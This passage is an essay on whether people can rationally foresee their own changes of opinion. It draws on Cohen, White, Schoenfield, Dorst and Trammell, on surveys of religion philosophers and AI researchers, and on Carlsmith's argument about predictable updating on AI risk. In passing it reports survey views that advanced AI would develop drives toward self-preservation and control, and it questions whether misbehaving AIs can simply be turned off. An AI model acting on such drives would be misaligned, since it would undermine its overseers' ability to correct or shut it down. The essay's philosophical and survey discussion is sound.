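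Cohen's argument depends on the principle that you lack good reason to believe a claim rather than its rival unless you can justifiably believe that your grounds are better than those of the people who accept the rival. Many people, when pressed, would admit that only their upbringing explains why they hold their view and not its rival. It seems to follow that these beliefs are irrational. He is not sure that the argument is sound, but finds it hard to say where it goes wrong.

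He does not think this problem undermines every inherited belief. Someone who would have believed in a flat earth if raised among flat-earthers can still say that the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming. The twins can't say the same about the evidence for their own views, since each would admit that her sister's grounds are about as good as hers.

Cohen also considers the reply that people inside a community know a deeper case for its views than outsiders do. He agrees that they often do, and that this helps explain how intelligent people come to disagree. But it doesn't help someone decide whether to keep their own belief, because they have no reason to think the other community's case looks shallower from the inside. The same is true of a student who finishes a year of study knowing a far richer case for AI risk than for the opposing view. They would need to know how rich the opposing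 case would have looked after a year among its defenders.

This argument applies whether the person learns about the influence before or after it happens. If Cohen had known in 1961 how each university would change his opinions, he could have seen that he would not acquire better grounds at Oxford than at Harvard. He would then have had no reason to adopt the Oxford view before he left and, by the same argument, no right to hold it after he arrived.

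### Causes as evidence of unreliability

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless causal explanation: someone thinks that Tom's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby is named Owen, which is usually a boy's name. This explanation gives both the cause of the belief and the person's grounds for it. An explanation like "because you went to Oxford" is unsettling since it seems to give a cause but no grounds.

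White replies to Cohen that facts about what caused a belief have no special power to undermine it. They matter only if they are evidence that the person formed the belief unreliably. Suppose that equal numbers of students go to each university, and that all of them come to accept the local view of the analytic/synthetic distinction. Whichever view is correct, half of the students are wrong. Accepting the local view is as unreliable as tossing a coin, which is a reason for doubt. But one could reach much the same conclusion without knowing where anyone studied, by noticing that equally able philosophers who know the same arguments are evenly divided.

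A foreseen influence is easy to assess in this way. Like the student of AI risk, Cohen could have estimated his conversion rates before leaving for Oxford. If he was just as likely to accept the distinction whether or not it was legitimate, his expected change of mind was no evidence either way.

It's less clear what should happen afterward, when the student also has the arguments. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, describes a logic student who solves a problem and then learns that a teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to slip a drug into their coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. Most philosophers would say that the student should become less confident of the answer. Schoenfield notes that White may disagree if the student's reasoning was in fact correct. On that view, someone who has studied the arguments well could keep their new belief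 even though they had good reason beforehand to distrust the process. But a student whose reasoning was faulty would feel just as entitled to keep theirs.

### Several reasonable standards

Schoenfield has a different explanation of why people may keep such beliefs. She defends permissivism, the view that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence. Paleontologists have disagreed about what killed the dinosaurs, for example, and it seems unlikely that everyone on one side was irrational or had missed some evidence. It would also be strange if rationality required a person to see an exact number of black ravens, such as 28, before believing that all ravens are black. In Schoenfield's version, people can reasonably reach different conclusions because they have different reasonable standards. Having standards involves thinking that they are a better guide to the truth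 than the alternatives, so people need not regard their conclusions as arbitrary.

The logic student has two possible reasons to lose confidence. They have grounds to suspect that their reasoning was irrational and that their answer is false. The drug raises both suspicions. Someone who grew up in a religious community might learn that, on the same evidence, they would have become an atheist elsewhere. If both sets of standards are reasonable, their belief would have been rational either way, so they have no grounds for the first suspicion. They still have grounds for the second, because they can no longer say, without relying on the reasoning in question, that their belief is probably true.

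Schoenfield argues that this second worry would rule out too many beliefs. Her example is a perfectly rational caveman who wonders whether God exists. No community has influenced him, but he knows that rational people can reach either answer. If he sets aside all his reasoning, he too has no reason to think his answer will be true. A rule that required him to give up his belief would forbid everyone from holding a belief on any question that rational people can answer in more than one way. Schoenfield therefore rejects the rule and concludes that people should reduce their confidence only when they have reason to think that an influence made them irrational.

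Her advice is different for a foreseen influence. Suppose someone offers you a pill that will replace your standards with other reasonable ones. You should refuse it if you care about having true beliefs, because you think your present standards are more likely to lead to them. But if you discover that you took such a pill long ago, you need not worry, because your beliefs are well supported according to the standards you now have.

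To make this consistent, Schoenfield has to restrict the reflection principle. She considers a version of Cohen's choice that White devised as an objection to permissivism. A person with no opinion about the analytic/synthetic distinction knows that studying at Harvard and studying at Oxford would lead them to opposite conclusions, each reached rationally and on the same evidence. Oxford then admits them and Harvard rejects them. Even a reflection principle limited to rational changes of mind would require them to adopt Oxford's view as soon as they heard. Schoenfield's replacement, Permissive Reflection, requires people to adopt an expected later belief only if they will reach it rationally, without losing information, and with the same standards they have now. She compares this case to that of an atheist who thinks theism is equally rational. He can admit that the local priest knows far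 more about the Bible and still not defer to him about miracles, because he weighs the evidence differently.

The applicant to William James University can therefore remain agnostic even if the professors' standards are reasonable. An applicant who enrolls anyway and becomes a theist can remain one. Each verdict makes sense by the person's standards at the time, but the two are uncomfortable together, because the theist can remember having been right to remain agnostic and may have learned nothing since that their earlier self would have accepted as evidence.

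Schoenfield is less confident that her permission covers Cohen's graduate school case than that it covers the religious community. People build many of their beliefs around standards they acquired in childhood, so those standards probably fit the rest of what they think. By graduate school, they already have standards that may favor a particular answer. A new belief may conflict with those standards without their noticing, and would then be irrational. Someone who spends a year studying AI risk has the same reason for concern. And they can use Schoenfield's defense only if they think that people who weigh the evidence differently, and dismiss the risk, are equally rational.

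### Evidence that is easier to read in one direction

A careful person's opinions might also drift without any change of standards. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) starts from the observation that people can often tell which way their opinions will move. Dorst owned both Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* and Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, and could predict that reading Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and reading Piketty less optimistic. He also describes an old friend, Dan, who became a bartender in a rural town when Dorst left for a university in a liberal city. Neither had a strong opinion about whether guns increase safety, but both could have foreseen that five years later Dan would be more inclined to think so and Dorst less.

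Differences in background beliefs or standards can explain why two people end up disagreeing, but Dorst argues that they can't explain how a rational person could expect *their own* opinion to move in a particular direction on average. The averaging rule in the standard models excludes this. Dorst traces the rule to an assumption that rational people are never unsure whether they are being rational. He rejects that assumption because evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure how to respond to it.

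Dorst's main illustration is a word-completion task. You see a string of letters and blanks, and have a few seconds to decide whether an English word fits. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on an online forum, gives the examples P_A_ET, which has a completion ("planet"), and P_G_ER, which does not. If you find a word, you know you should be certain there is one. If you don't, there may be no word, or you may have missed it, and you can't easily tell how much your failure should count. Dorst thinks your confidence that there is a word should then stay close to what it was before you looked.

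Suppose, for example, that half of all strings have a completion, and that you find the word in half of those. You will find a word a quarter of the time and raise your credence from 0.50 to 1. Suppose that the rest of the time you lower it only to 0.45. Your expected future credence is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, so you can foresee that looking at the string will, on average, make you more confident that it has a completion.

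Even so, looking for a word is sensible. If you find one, you will be right that the string has a completion. If you don't, there is a one-in-three chance that it has one, because you will find nothing in 75 of every 100 strings, and 25 of those 75 have a completion. Your credence of 0.45 will be too high, but closer to the correct figure than 0.50 was. For any bet on that string, you would do at least as well by letting your later self decide. Dorst therefore considers such changes rational, and proves that if a rational update is one you should expect to help you in this way, people can rationally foresee the direction of their own shifts if and only if their evidence is ambiguous.

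The problem arises when you repeat this over many strings. Suppose you look at 100 strings and find 25 words, as you expected. Beforehand, your credence that more than half of the strings have completions was about 0.46. Now you are certain about 25 of them and have a credence of 0.45 in each of the other 75, so you expect about 59 completions in all. If you treat the strings as independent, your credence that more than half have completions will be about 0.97. You could have predicted before you began that you would become nearly certain of a claim you thought slightly less likely than not.

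Dorst uses this to explain how people's views can diverge even though each step they take seems sensible. He suggests that ordinary debates contain the same imbalance. People find it easier to spot flaws in arguments against their views than in arguments for them, and a skillful advocate makes one side's evidence clearer than the other's. A student of AI risk might read a well-stated argument for the risk every week and suspect each time that it has a flaw they can't identify. The argument is like a word they have found, and the suspected flaw is like a word they may have missed. A student surrounded by skeptics might have the opposite experience.

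### Objections to the word task

A natural objection is that failing to find a word is also evidence. A person who knows that they find half of the available words should lower their credence to 1/3 when they find nothing. Their expected future credence is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50, so they will not drift however many strings they look at. If they don't know their success rate, they can average over the possible rates and still avoid drifting. On this view, someone who stays at 0.45 has made an ordinary mistake, much like the person who registers when a coin lands heads but not when it lands tails.

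Under the squared penalty described earlier, a person who doesn't look at the string and stays at 0.50 has a penalty of 0.25. A person who looks, and falls only to 0.45 when they find nothing, has an expected penalty of about 0.18. Falling to 1/3 would reduce it to about 0.17. So the ambiguous update is better than not looking, as Dorst requires, but it isn't the best available to someone who knows how often they find words. Whether it is still rational depends on how much self-knowledge rationality requires. Dorst can answer that a person may be reasonably unsure what their failure to find a word supports, and that they can't be faulted for not following a rule they can't reliably apply.

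It is also unclear how much of real life resembles the word task. Dorst's everyday examples of predictable shifts in opinion include reading only the most alarming climate reports and spending an hour searching online for the causes of a strange pain. People can foresee how their opinions will change in these cases. But many would call the first a case of deliberately consuming biased news, which is a good reason to discount the resulting opinion. Explaining the shift by ambiguous evidence requires showing that the person could not have corrected for the bias.

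Dorst also has a personal reason for wanting a rational explanation. His own views about guns were as predictable as Dan's. If predictable shifts are irrational, he would have to admit that his views are irrational, and he thinks he could not coherently do that while still holding them. This reason doesn't show that the explanation is correct. Cohen faced the same choice and seriously considered whether he should give up his beliefs.

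Who is right may not matter much to someone planning a year of study. Even if every step is rational, they can foresee that the series will leave them too confident by their present standards, so they should discount the final credence. In the example of the 100 strings, they should discount a final credence of 0.97 to about 0.46. They can also correct the drift as they go by keeping a count. A person who has found 25 words in 100 strings, and knows that they find about half the words, can work out that there were probably about 50.

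### Ideas one cannot yet formulate

The person looking at P_G_ER knows what they are looking for, but a beginner in a new field will meet ideas they can't describe in advance. This causes a different problem for the reflection principle. The derivation from conditionalization assumed that a person could list everything they might learn and had a credence in each item. Nobody can do this for a concept they have never encountered. When they do encounter it, they can't conditionalize in the usual way, because their old credence function assigned no credence to claims that involve it.

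Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have proposed a reflection principle for this kind of growth in awareness. Even if people can't say what new ideas they will meet, they may have expectations about how those ideas will affect their credences in claims they already understand. Under a principle of this sort, they should match their present credences to those expectations.

Suppose a detective has two suspects and, on the evidence so far, gives credence 0.60 to the butler's guilt and 0.40 to the gardener's. The detective knows from experience that in half of such cases a new suspect turns up whom nobody had thought of. When this happens, the new suspect typically deserves a credence of 0.50, which leaves 0.30 for the butler and 0.20 for the gardener. The detective's expected future credence in the butler's guilt is therefore 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. By the same calculation it is 0.30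 for the gardener, which leaves 0.25 for a new suspect. The detective should have these credences now, and can work them out from past cases without knowing who the new suspect might be.

Someone new to AI risk is in a similar position if they can think of only one or two ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They may expect to hear of others and to become more worried each time. If they think those other routes will deserve the credence they come to give them, they should already assign some probability to routes they have not thought of. They should then no longer expect their overall credence in a catastrophe to rise on average. Hearing about a particular route may still raise it, but finding fewer plausible routes than they had supposed should lower it.

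The student should make the same allowance for safeguards and for objections they have not thought of. A reading list can introduce many new ideas on one side of a question and few on the other. Even if each idea is a real discovery and the student weighs it correctly, they would end up with an unbalanced view if they took the list to be representative.

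## Why those who study a claim deeply tend to believe it

People who forecast their own change of mind usually reason from what happened to others. The student who expects to have a credence of 0.40 after a year of reading about AI risk has probably noticed that people who have read a lot about it tend to take it seriously. Even if they do, this may be a poor basis for the forecast because it may reflect a selection effect, a pattern in a group that comes from how people joined it rather than from what they learned there. In that case, the student's mistake would be expecting to reach 0.40, and their later judgment might still be entirely trustworthy.

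### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell described one way this can happen in a blog post, which the pseudonymous writer Noosphere89 quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025), on the rationalist forum LessWrong. In his account, people occasionally come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments, and those who don't find it compelling enough leave. The others explain what still bothers them, hear a second round in reply, and again decide whether to go on. How compelling a round seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error, and these errors average zero.

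Suppose 1,000 people start, there are four rounds, and each round loses 30 percent of those who hear it.

| Round | Hear it | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| 3 | 490 | 147 | 343 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 | 240 |

All 240 people who finish believe the claim. If all 1,000 had to sit through every round, and believing the claim meant accepting all four, still only 240, or 24 percent, would believe it. That figure may be too low, since a later round might answer the objection that made someone leave. But even if a quarter of the 760 who left came to believe after hearing the whole case, only 43 percent of the full group would believe.

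The example leaves open whether the claim is true. If each round loses 30 percent of its audience whether or not the claim is true, the finishers will all be believers in both cases, and their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The number of starters who finish could be informative. If each round would keep 80 percent of its audience when the claim is true and 70 percent when it is false, about 410 people would finish in the first case and 240 in the second. An outsider who meets only the finishers cannot tell these cases apart.

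A student who has resolved to complete the year whatever happens is like the people who have to hear every round. The student would estimate the chance of conversion as nearly certain if they looked only at students who finished, but as about one in four if they looked at everyone who started.

The random errors matter too. Suppose a round deserves 5 points out of 10, half the audience gives it a 7 and half a 3, and anyone who gives it at least 5 stays. The audience judges the round correctly on average, but everyone who stays has overrated it by 2 points. So the believers can have ordinary judgment and no bias toward the claim, and still be collectively too impressed by the arguments.

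### Why each objection looks weak

Trammell finds the effect more disturbing when the case for a claim is a long, loose inference in which each step is plausible on its own. Different people then reject different steps, and most observers would accept whichever step a given skeptic rejected.

Suppose the four rounds above are four steps in one argument, and that a person's opinion of one step is unrelated to their opinion of the others. A believer meets one skeptic who rejects the first step and another who rejects the third. Seventy percent of people, including every other believer, would accept the first step, and the same is true of the third. Most skeptics would also side with the believers on any given step. If all 1,000 people heard the whole argument, 760 would reject at least one step, but only 300 would reject the first, so 61 percent of the skeptics would accept it.

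The believer can therefore truthfully say that most people who know the arguments accept the claim, and that most people disagree with each skeptic's particular reason for doubting it. Yet three-quarters of the original group would reject the claim if they heard the whole case. Similarly, a person who is 70 percent confident of each of four unrelated steps may see no reason to object to any single step, but should be only 24 percent confident that all four are correct.

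The skeptics' objections may also look weak because they are weak. The model shows only that they would tend to look weak to believers whether or not they are.

### What bad criticism is worth

In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter Raemon complained that this treats the question as one of whom to defer to and ignores what the critics wrote. Raemon had once held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because it was complicated and a clever arguer might have made it convincing even if it was false. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly because critics who had engaged with the arguments, including the economist Robin Hanson, didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon has since found critics who do address most of the real points. Some offer perspectives that might change what people should do about AI, but Raemon thinks none gives a good reason to believe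 it isn't extremely risky.

Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but thought this evidence is limited because selection is usually very strong and very hard to remove.

Raemon's evidence is hard to weigh because, under Trammell's model, we should expect bad criticism anyway. A person who leaves after the first round has not heard the other three, so if they publish their objection, believers will notice at once that it overlooks a familiar reply. People who find a claim silly after one round also rarely spend years mastering its literature to refute it properly. A critic's failure to find a good objection is more informative if the critic knew the whole case and had a strong reason to look for a flaw. Raemon's evidence is also more useful to someone who can already judge whether a critic has missed the point, which a beginner often can't.

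Another writer, 1a3orn, whose remarks Noosphere89 reproduced, suggested that a movement can even benefit from a bad argument near the start. 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible story drives away everyone except the people most likely to pay. An implausible early argument similarly drives away people who might have found the flaws in later ones. An abrasive leader may have the same effect, since fewer outsiders will bother to read what they write. Nobody has to intend this, because 1a3orn thinks belief systems with this structure may survive better than others.

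In the worked example, 460 people leave during the last three rounds, knowing at least part of the deeper case. If the first round drove away 90 percent of its audience instead of 30 percent, and the later arguments were just as good, only 100 people would hear the second round. Of those, 34 would finish and about 66 would leave along the way. If one in every hundred of these late leavers writes a serious rebuttal, the movement in the original example will face four or five rebuttals, and the one that loses 90 percent in the first round will probably face one or none.

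Charlie Steiner questioned whether people hear arguments one after another and stop at the first bad one. They may instead encounter all of them at different rates and lose patience with the whole subject. Steiner didn't think this would make much difference, and it wouldn't, as long as most of the people who lose patience are still unconvinced.

### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are far more likely to believe in God than other philosophers are. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) brings together several surveys. In the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 72.3 percent of the 47 philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. Two of De Cruz's earlier surveys, one of them with Johan De Smedt, had larger samples of specialists. In one, 73.1 percent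 of the 271 philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 23.9 percent of the other philosophers. In the other, 60.5 percent of the 119 philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 15 percent of the others.

One could take the specialists' tendency to believe as expert testimony. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that the relevant experts are those who have studied the arguments for God's existence most deeply, since a leading philosopher of language may never have looked closely at them. But the figures would be the same if believers were more inclined to take up the subject. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know what the specialists believed before they studied it.

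For her 2018 survey, De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion, including graduate students, through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and analyzed 139 replies. When she asked why they had chosen the field, 36 percent mentioned their religious identity or a religious experience. Including those who mentioned their upbringing raises the share to 43.9 percent. A third of respondents mentioned philosophical interest. Only 10 people, all Christians, said they wanted to spread or defend their views.

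De Cruz also asked whether their religious beliefs had changed. Seventeen had gone from belief to nonbelief or agnosticism, often as undergraduates when they encountered philosophical objections to theism, and thirteen had gone the other way. She points out that 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics were once believers, while only 11 of the 85 current theists were once nonbelievers, a statistically significant difference. This makes it seem as though philosophy mostly undermines faith.

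Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, objects that one has to account for how many respondents were theists. De Cruz's figures allow this for the 118 people who are now theists, atheists or agnostics, assuming each of them changed sides at most once.

| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer before | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Nonbeliever before | 11 | 21 | 32 |
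| Total now | 85 | 33 | 118 |

Of the 86 who started as believers, 12 (14 percent) lost their belief. Of the 32 who started as nonbelievers, 11 (34 percent) gained it. So a nonbeliever in this group was more likely to change sides than a believer. But because the group started with many more believers, almost as many people gained belief as lost it, and the share of believers only fell from 73 percent to 72 percent. Almost all of the gap between these philosophers and their colleagues seems to have been there at the start.

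An atheist planning to study philosophy of religion would be badly wrong to forecast a 70 percent chance of becoming a theist because 70 percent of specialists are theists. The 34 percent figure is a better guide, though it comes from only 32 people and is probably still too high. It relies on people's memories of their former beliefs, and some of them may have changed their minds before they studied the subject or for unrelated reasons. De Cruz's sample also leaves out everyone who left the field, so it would miss a student who lost both their faith and their interest in the question and went on to specialize in logic. Losing faith can also lead people into the field. One professor lost hers during an introductory philosophy course and took up the subject partly to understand what had happened.

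These results fit selection at entry into the field better than they fit Trammell's gradual loss of people over several rounds, which De Cruz did not set out to measure. Other work she cites gives his mechanism some support, because it found that theists judged arguments for God's existence more favorably and atheists judged arguments against it more favorably. If people judge arguments this way, those who arrive sympathetic will find more of the rounds compelling and tend to stay longer. Among those who stayed in the field, the most common effects of study were milder than conversion. Twenty-three people said their religious views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and 22 said their views had become less extreme.

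### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys on AI risk show similar correlations. The largest, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, replied. In one question, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The median estimate was 9 percent among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 5 percent among those who had thought about them little or very little.

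Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference on a question about the long-run effects of AI that reaches human level at all tasks. In one breakdown, 71 percent of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of the 621 who had thought little. These figures are hard to accept because another breakdown in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5 percent, which is impossible if 71 percent of one group gave more than 10. The two breakdowns also conflict about extremely good outcomes. The gap between 5 and 9 percent is safer to rely on.

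Grace and colleagues say the association is difficult to interpret. Thinking more about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about it a lot because it already worries them.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with several terms from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Another term was "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave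 badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him as having shown that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to the main safety considerations than others, but his data don't establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

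A few people may also account for some of the relationship. About 9 percent of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a safety fellowship. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Roughly 25 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight" well, so the 15 percent of them who trusted the off switch were about four people. If all the safety researchers knew the term and none trusted the off switch, the share among the remaining people who knew it would be about a quarter, which is still below 41 percent but much closer to it.

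Familiarity with a term is also an imperfect measure of whether someone has considered the idea. Most of Field's respondents didn't know what instrumental convergence was, but 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could use Field's reasoning to suggest instead that worry about AI comes from not knowing enough engineering.

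The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) provides some evidence against that suggestion. About 40 percent of the students surveyed agreed with a well-known 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree (p = 0.005). But students choose their classes, and those who already think AI could end civilization have more reason than most to take one on AI.

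The clearest sign of how strong selection can be comes from people who hadn't yet received the instruction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, polled before it began, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers answering a similar question in the 2023 survey gave a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. The organizers think self-selection probably explains part of the difference, though their question had slightly different wording and answer options, and AI had advanced considerably since the survey. Someone who polled the audience only afterward and compared the answers with those of the AI researchers might have credited the event with opinions that people already held.

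### Learning and selection in the same figures

Larger samples would not solve this problem. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, 400 have studied AI risk in depth. Of those 400, 280 (70 percent) are worried about it, compared with 180 (30 percent) of the other 600.

Either learning or selection could produce exactly these numbers. Perhaps 300 of the 1,000 people were worried at first, and the 400 who studied the subject were as worried as the group overall, with 120 worried people among them. Study then convinced another 160. Or perhaps 460 people were worried from the start, and 280 of them studied the subject because they were worried, along with 120 of the 540 who weren't. In that case, nobody changed their mind.

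The two histories imply different forecasts for someone who isn't worried yet. If learning produced the figures, study convinced 160 of the 280 people who began it unworried, so a newcomer like them has a 57 percent chance of being convinced, but if selection produced the figures, the chance is zero. The figures could also come from any mixture of the two, or from Trammell's process, in which many people begin to study, lose interest when the arguments fail to persuade them, and later tell a survey that they have given the subject little thought.

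De Cruz could at least partly separate these histories because she asked people what they used to believe. Neither Field nor Grace and colleagues asked how worried their respondents had been before they thought about the subject or learned its vocabulary. For a student at 0.05, the most useful comparison would be with people who also started near 0.05 and studied the question for an unrelated reason, such as a course requirement. That group should include those who came away bored.

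## The argument for raising one's estimate of AI risk now

People can also forecast a change of mind by imagining how they will react to future events, without relying on what happened to others. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023), Carlsmith asks how worried readers will be once they can see much more capable AI up close. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI risk after trying a new system such as GPT-4 and finding it impressive. That makes sense if the system surprised them. But Carlsmith expected people to keep reacting this way to progress they could have predicted, and thought they should do some of the worrying in advance.

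### From an expected reaction to a present credence

Suppose you are 80 percent confident that GPT-6, which was two generations away when Carlsmith wrote, will be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. You will think a catastrophe 50 percent likely if it is and 10 percent likely if it isn't. Your credence in a catastrophe should now be 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42.

If someone simply asked you for the risk of an AI catastrophe, you might say 10 percent, because nothing around you feels dangerous. You might do little better by considering separately the cases where GPT-6 is and isn't scary smart. GPT-6 may seem so remote that you put the risk at only 20 percent even if it is scary smart, which gives 18 percent overall. You would then agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, on the condition that the sale goes ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. You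 now think the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, but when the time comes you will think it is worth $50.

Carlsmith thinks he has often made this kind of mistake. A friend once told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. Months later he read a paper in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation. But he would already have thought it very likely that he would see something like this, so the paper should have changed his belief very little.

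Carlsmith came to think that he had made a similar mistake in a 2021 report, which put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 percent. This is a credence in the catastrophe itself, whereas the student's 0.05 is a credence that the argument for AI risk is sound. The report also gave a 65 percent chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. If only such systems could cause the catastrophe, its probability once they exist is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8 percent. Carlsmith was therefore predicting that, when he saw machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92 percent confident that they would not cause a catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent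 a year later. If he still gave such systems a 65 percent chance of being built, his new estimate implies a risk of more than 15 percent once they exist.

The 5 percent may also have been too low for a reason unrelated to fear. Carlsmith's report broke the path to catastrophe into several steps and multiplied their probabilities. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that this framing may bias people toward low estimates, because it focuses on avoiding a catastrophe rather than on reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. For example, a disaster that requires four independent steps, each 50 percent likely, has about a 6 percent chance of happening. But if safety requires four independent successes, each 90 percent likely, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of them fails.

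### Very confident skeptics and pessimists

Someone who trusts their own credence should give it at most a 1/x chance of growing x-fold. Carlsmith applies this limit to a published estimate of AI risk, one in five million. Someone who holds that estimate should see at most a one-in-50,000 chance of ever raising it to 1 percent. Suppose GPT-6 comes out and they start to feel that a catastrophe may be 1 percent likely after all. If the model's abilities caused the change, they should have given those abilities at most a one-in-50,000 chance beforehand.

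Many skeptics would say instead that the model was on trend and that they had given it better than even odds. In that case, its arrival can't double their credence, which must stay below two in five million. Others say they will take the risk seriously when they see conventional academic support, such as a paper in *Nature*. If they think there is a 10 percent chance of such a paper, and that it would raise their credence to 1 percent, their credence should already be at least 0.1 percent.

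The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. Anyone with that credence should think there is at most a 1 percent chance that it will ever fall to 90 percent, since their credence in survival would have to rise a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent.

A person who has broken the limit shouldn't let their old figure stop them from raising their estimate. Moving from one in five million to 20 percent is a millionfold increase, but the first figure may have been much too low. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better estimate. He says the same of his own estimate of 5 percent, which more than doubled even though he should have given that less than an even chance.

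### When worry should rise before it falls

Carlsmith thinks people who consider a catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to become less worried over time. If they are right, they should see reassuring signs, such as a slowdown in progress or better methods for inspecting what AI systems are doing. Skeptics who privately expect to become more worried need to explain why they aren't more worried already.

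The boat heading for a possible waterfall is an exception, because the passenger's credence in dying rises from 8 percent to 10 percent and then falls if the waterfall turns out to be small. Katja Grace suggested that example to Carlsmith, along with one about a long car trip that has a 10 percent chance of being cancelled. The probability of an accident rises slightly as the departure time approaches and nobody cancels, then falls with every mile driven.

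Carlsmith's original estimate works the same way. If the 5 percent had been right, learning that someone had built the relevant systems would have raised it to about 8 percent, and it would have fallen again as the years passed safely. A person with these numbers can therefore expect to become more worried without having made a mistake, but only by about three percentage points on average. If they are sure that seeing such systems would take them to 50 percent, they can't both trust that reaction and keep the 5 percent.

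The argument also requires that the waterfall give no early warning of its size. If researchers could find out whether AI systems were dangerous before anyone built the most capable ones, a skeptic should expect the results to be mostly reassuring. Carlsmith thinks some dangers will give little warning and others will give clues, so he leaves open whether one should expect worry to rise or fall first.

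### Whether the later fear deserves trust

Carlsmith admits that it is a judgment call whether a later fear of AI is like the fear of flying, which nervous passengers are right to discount in advance. He tends to trust his later self, partly because it will have far more information about how AI turned out. He also thinks that being close to something helps people grasp what their beliefs about it mean. For example, he would trust a soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means, even if a journalist has the accurate casualty count.

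The second reason gives weaker support for a higher credence than the first. The soldier understands better how terrible a casualty is, but the journalist may still know better how many there have been. A probability of catastrophe is more like the casualty count. Seeing advanced AI could make a person care much more about a 10 percent risk without giving them any reason to think it is 20 percent. But a detached view has less of an advantage here than it does with flying, because nervous passengers can compare their fear with crash statistics and nobody has similar statistics for advanced AI.

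People may also be too calm when they see AI firsthand. Carlsmith notes that a machine that once seemed frightening can seem ordinary when it arrives, because its user is sitting in the same apartment with the same back pain. Even so, he thinks people who would defer to a more frightened later self should also defer to a calmer one. He once heard someone worried about AI say they would accept observations as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort, and he thinks evidence can't work this way.

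A simple case shows how much this symmetry matters. Suppose you think the next generation of AI is equally likely to leave your estimate of AI risk at 30 percent or at 2 percent. If you trust both reactions, your credence now should be 16 percent. But suppose you plan to dismiss the calmer reaction as complacency and stay at 16 percent if it comes. Your expected future credence is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 16 = 23 percent, so you should already be at 23 percent. Repeating this reasoning pushes your credence toward 30 percent before you have seen the new AI.

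### Seeing systems, reading arguments and joining a community

The averaging works the same way whether new systems, books or friends change a person's mind, but Carlsmith's reasons for trusting the later self fit new systems best. Those systems provide evidence that doesn't exist yet, and skeptics can examine it too. Most of what a student will read during a year of study already exists, and someone who cares about the subject probably chose it. New systems can also fall short of expectations. If the planned year of study would almost never leave someone less worried than before, Carlsmith's demand for equal deference gives the student a reason to distrust that year.

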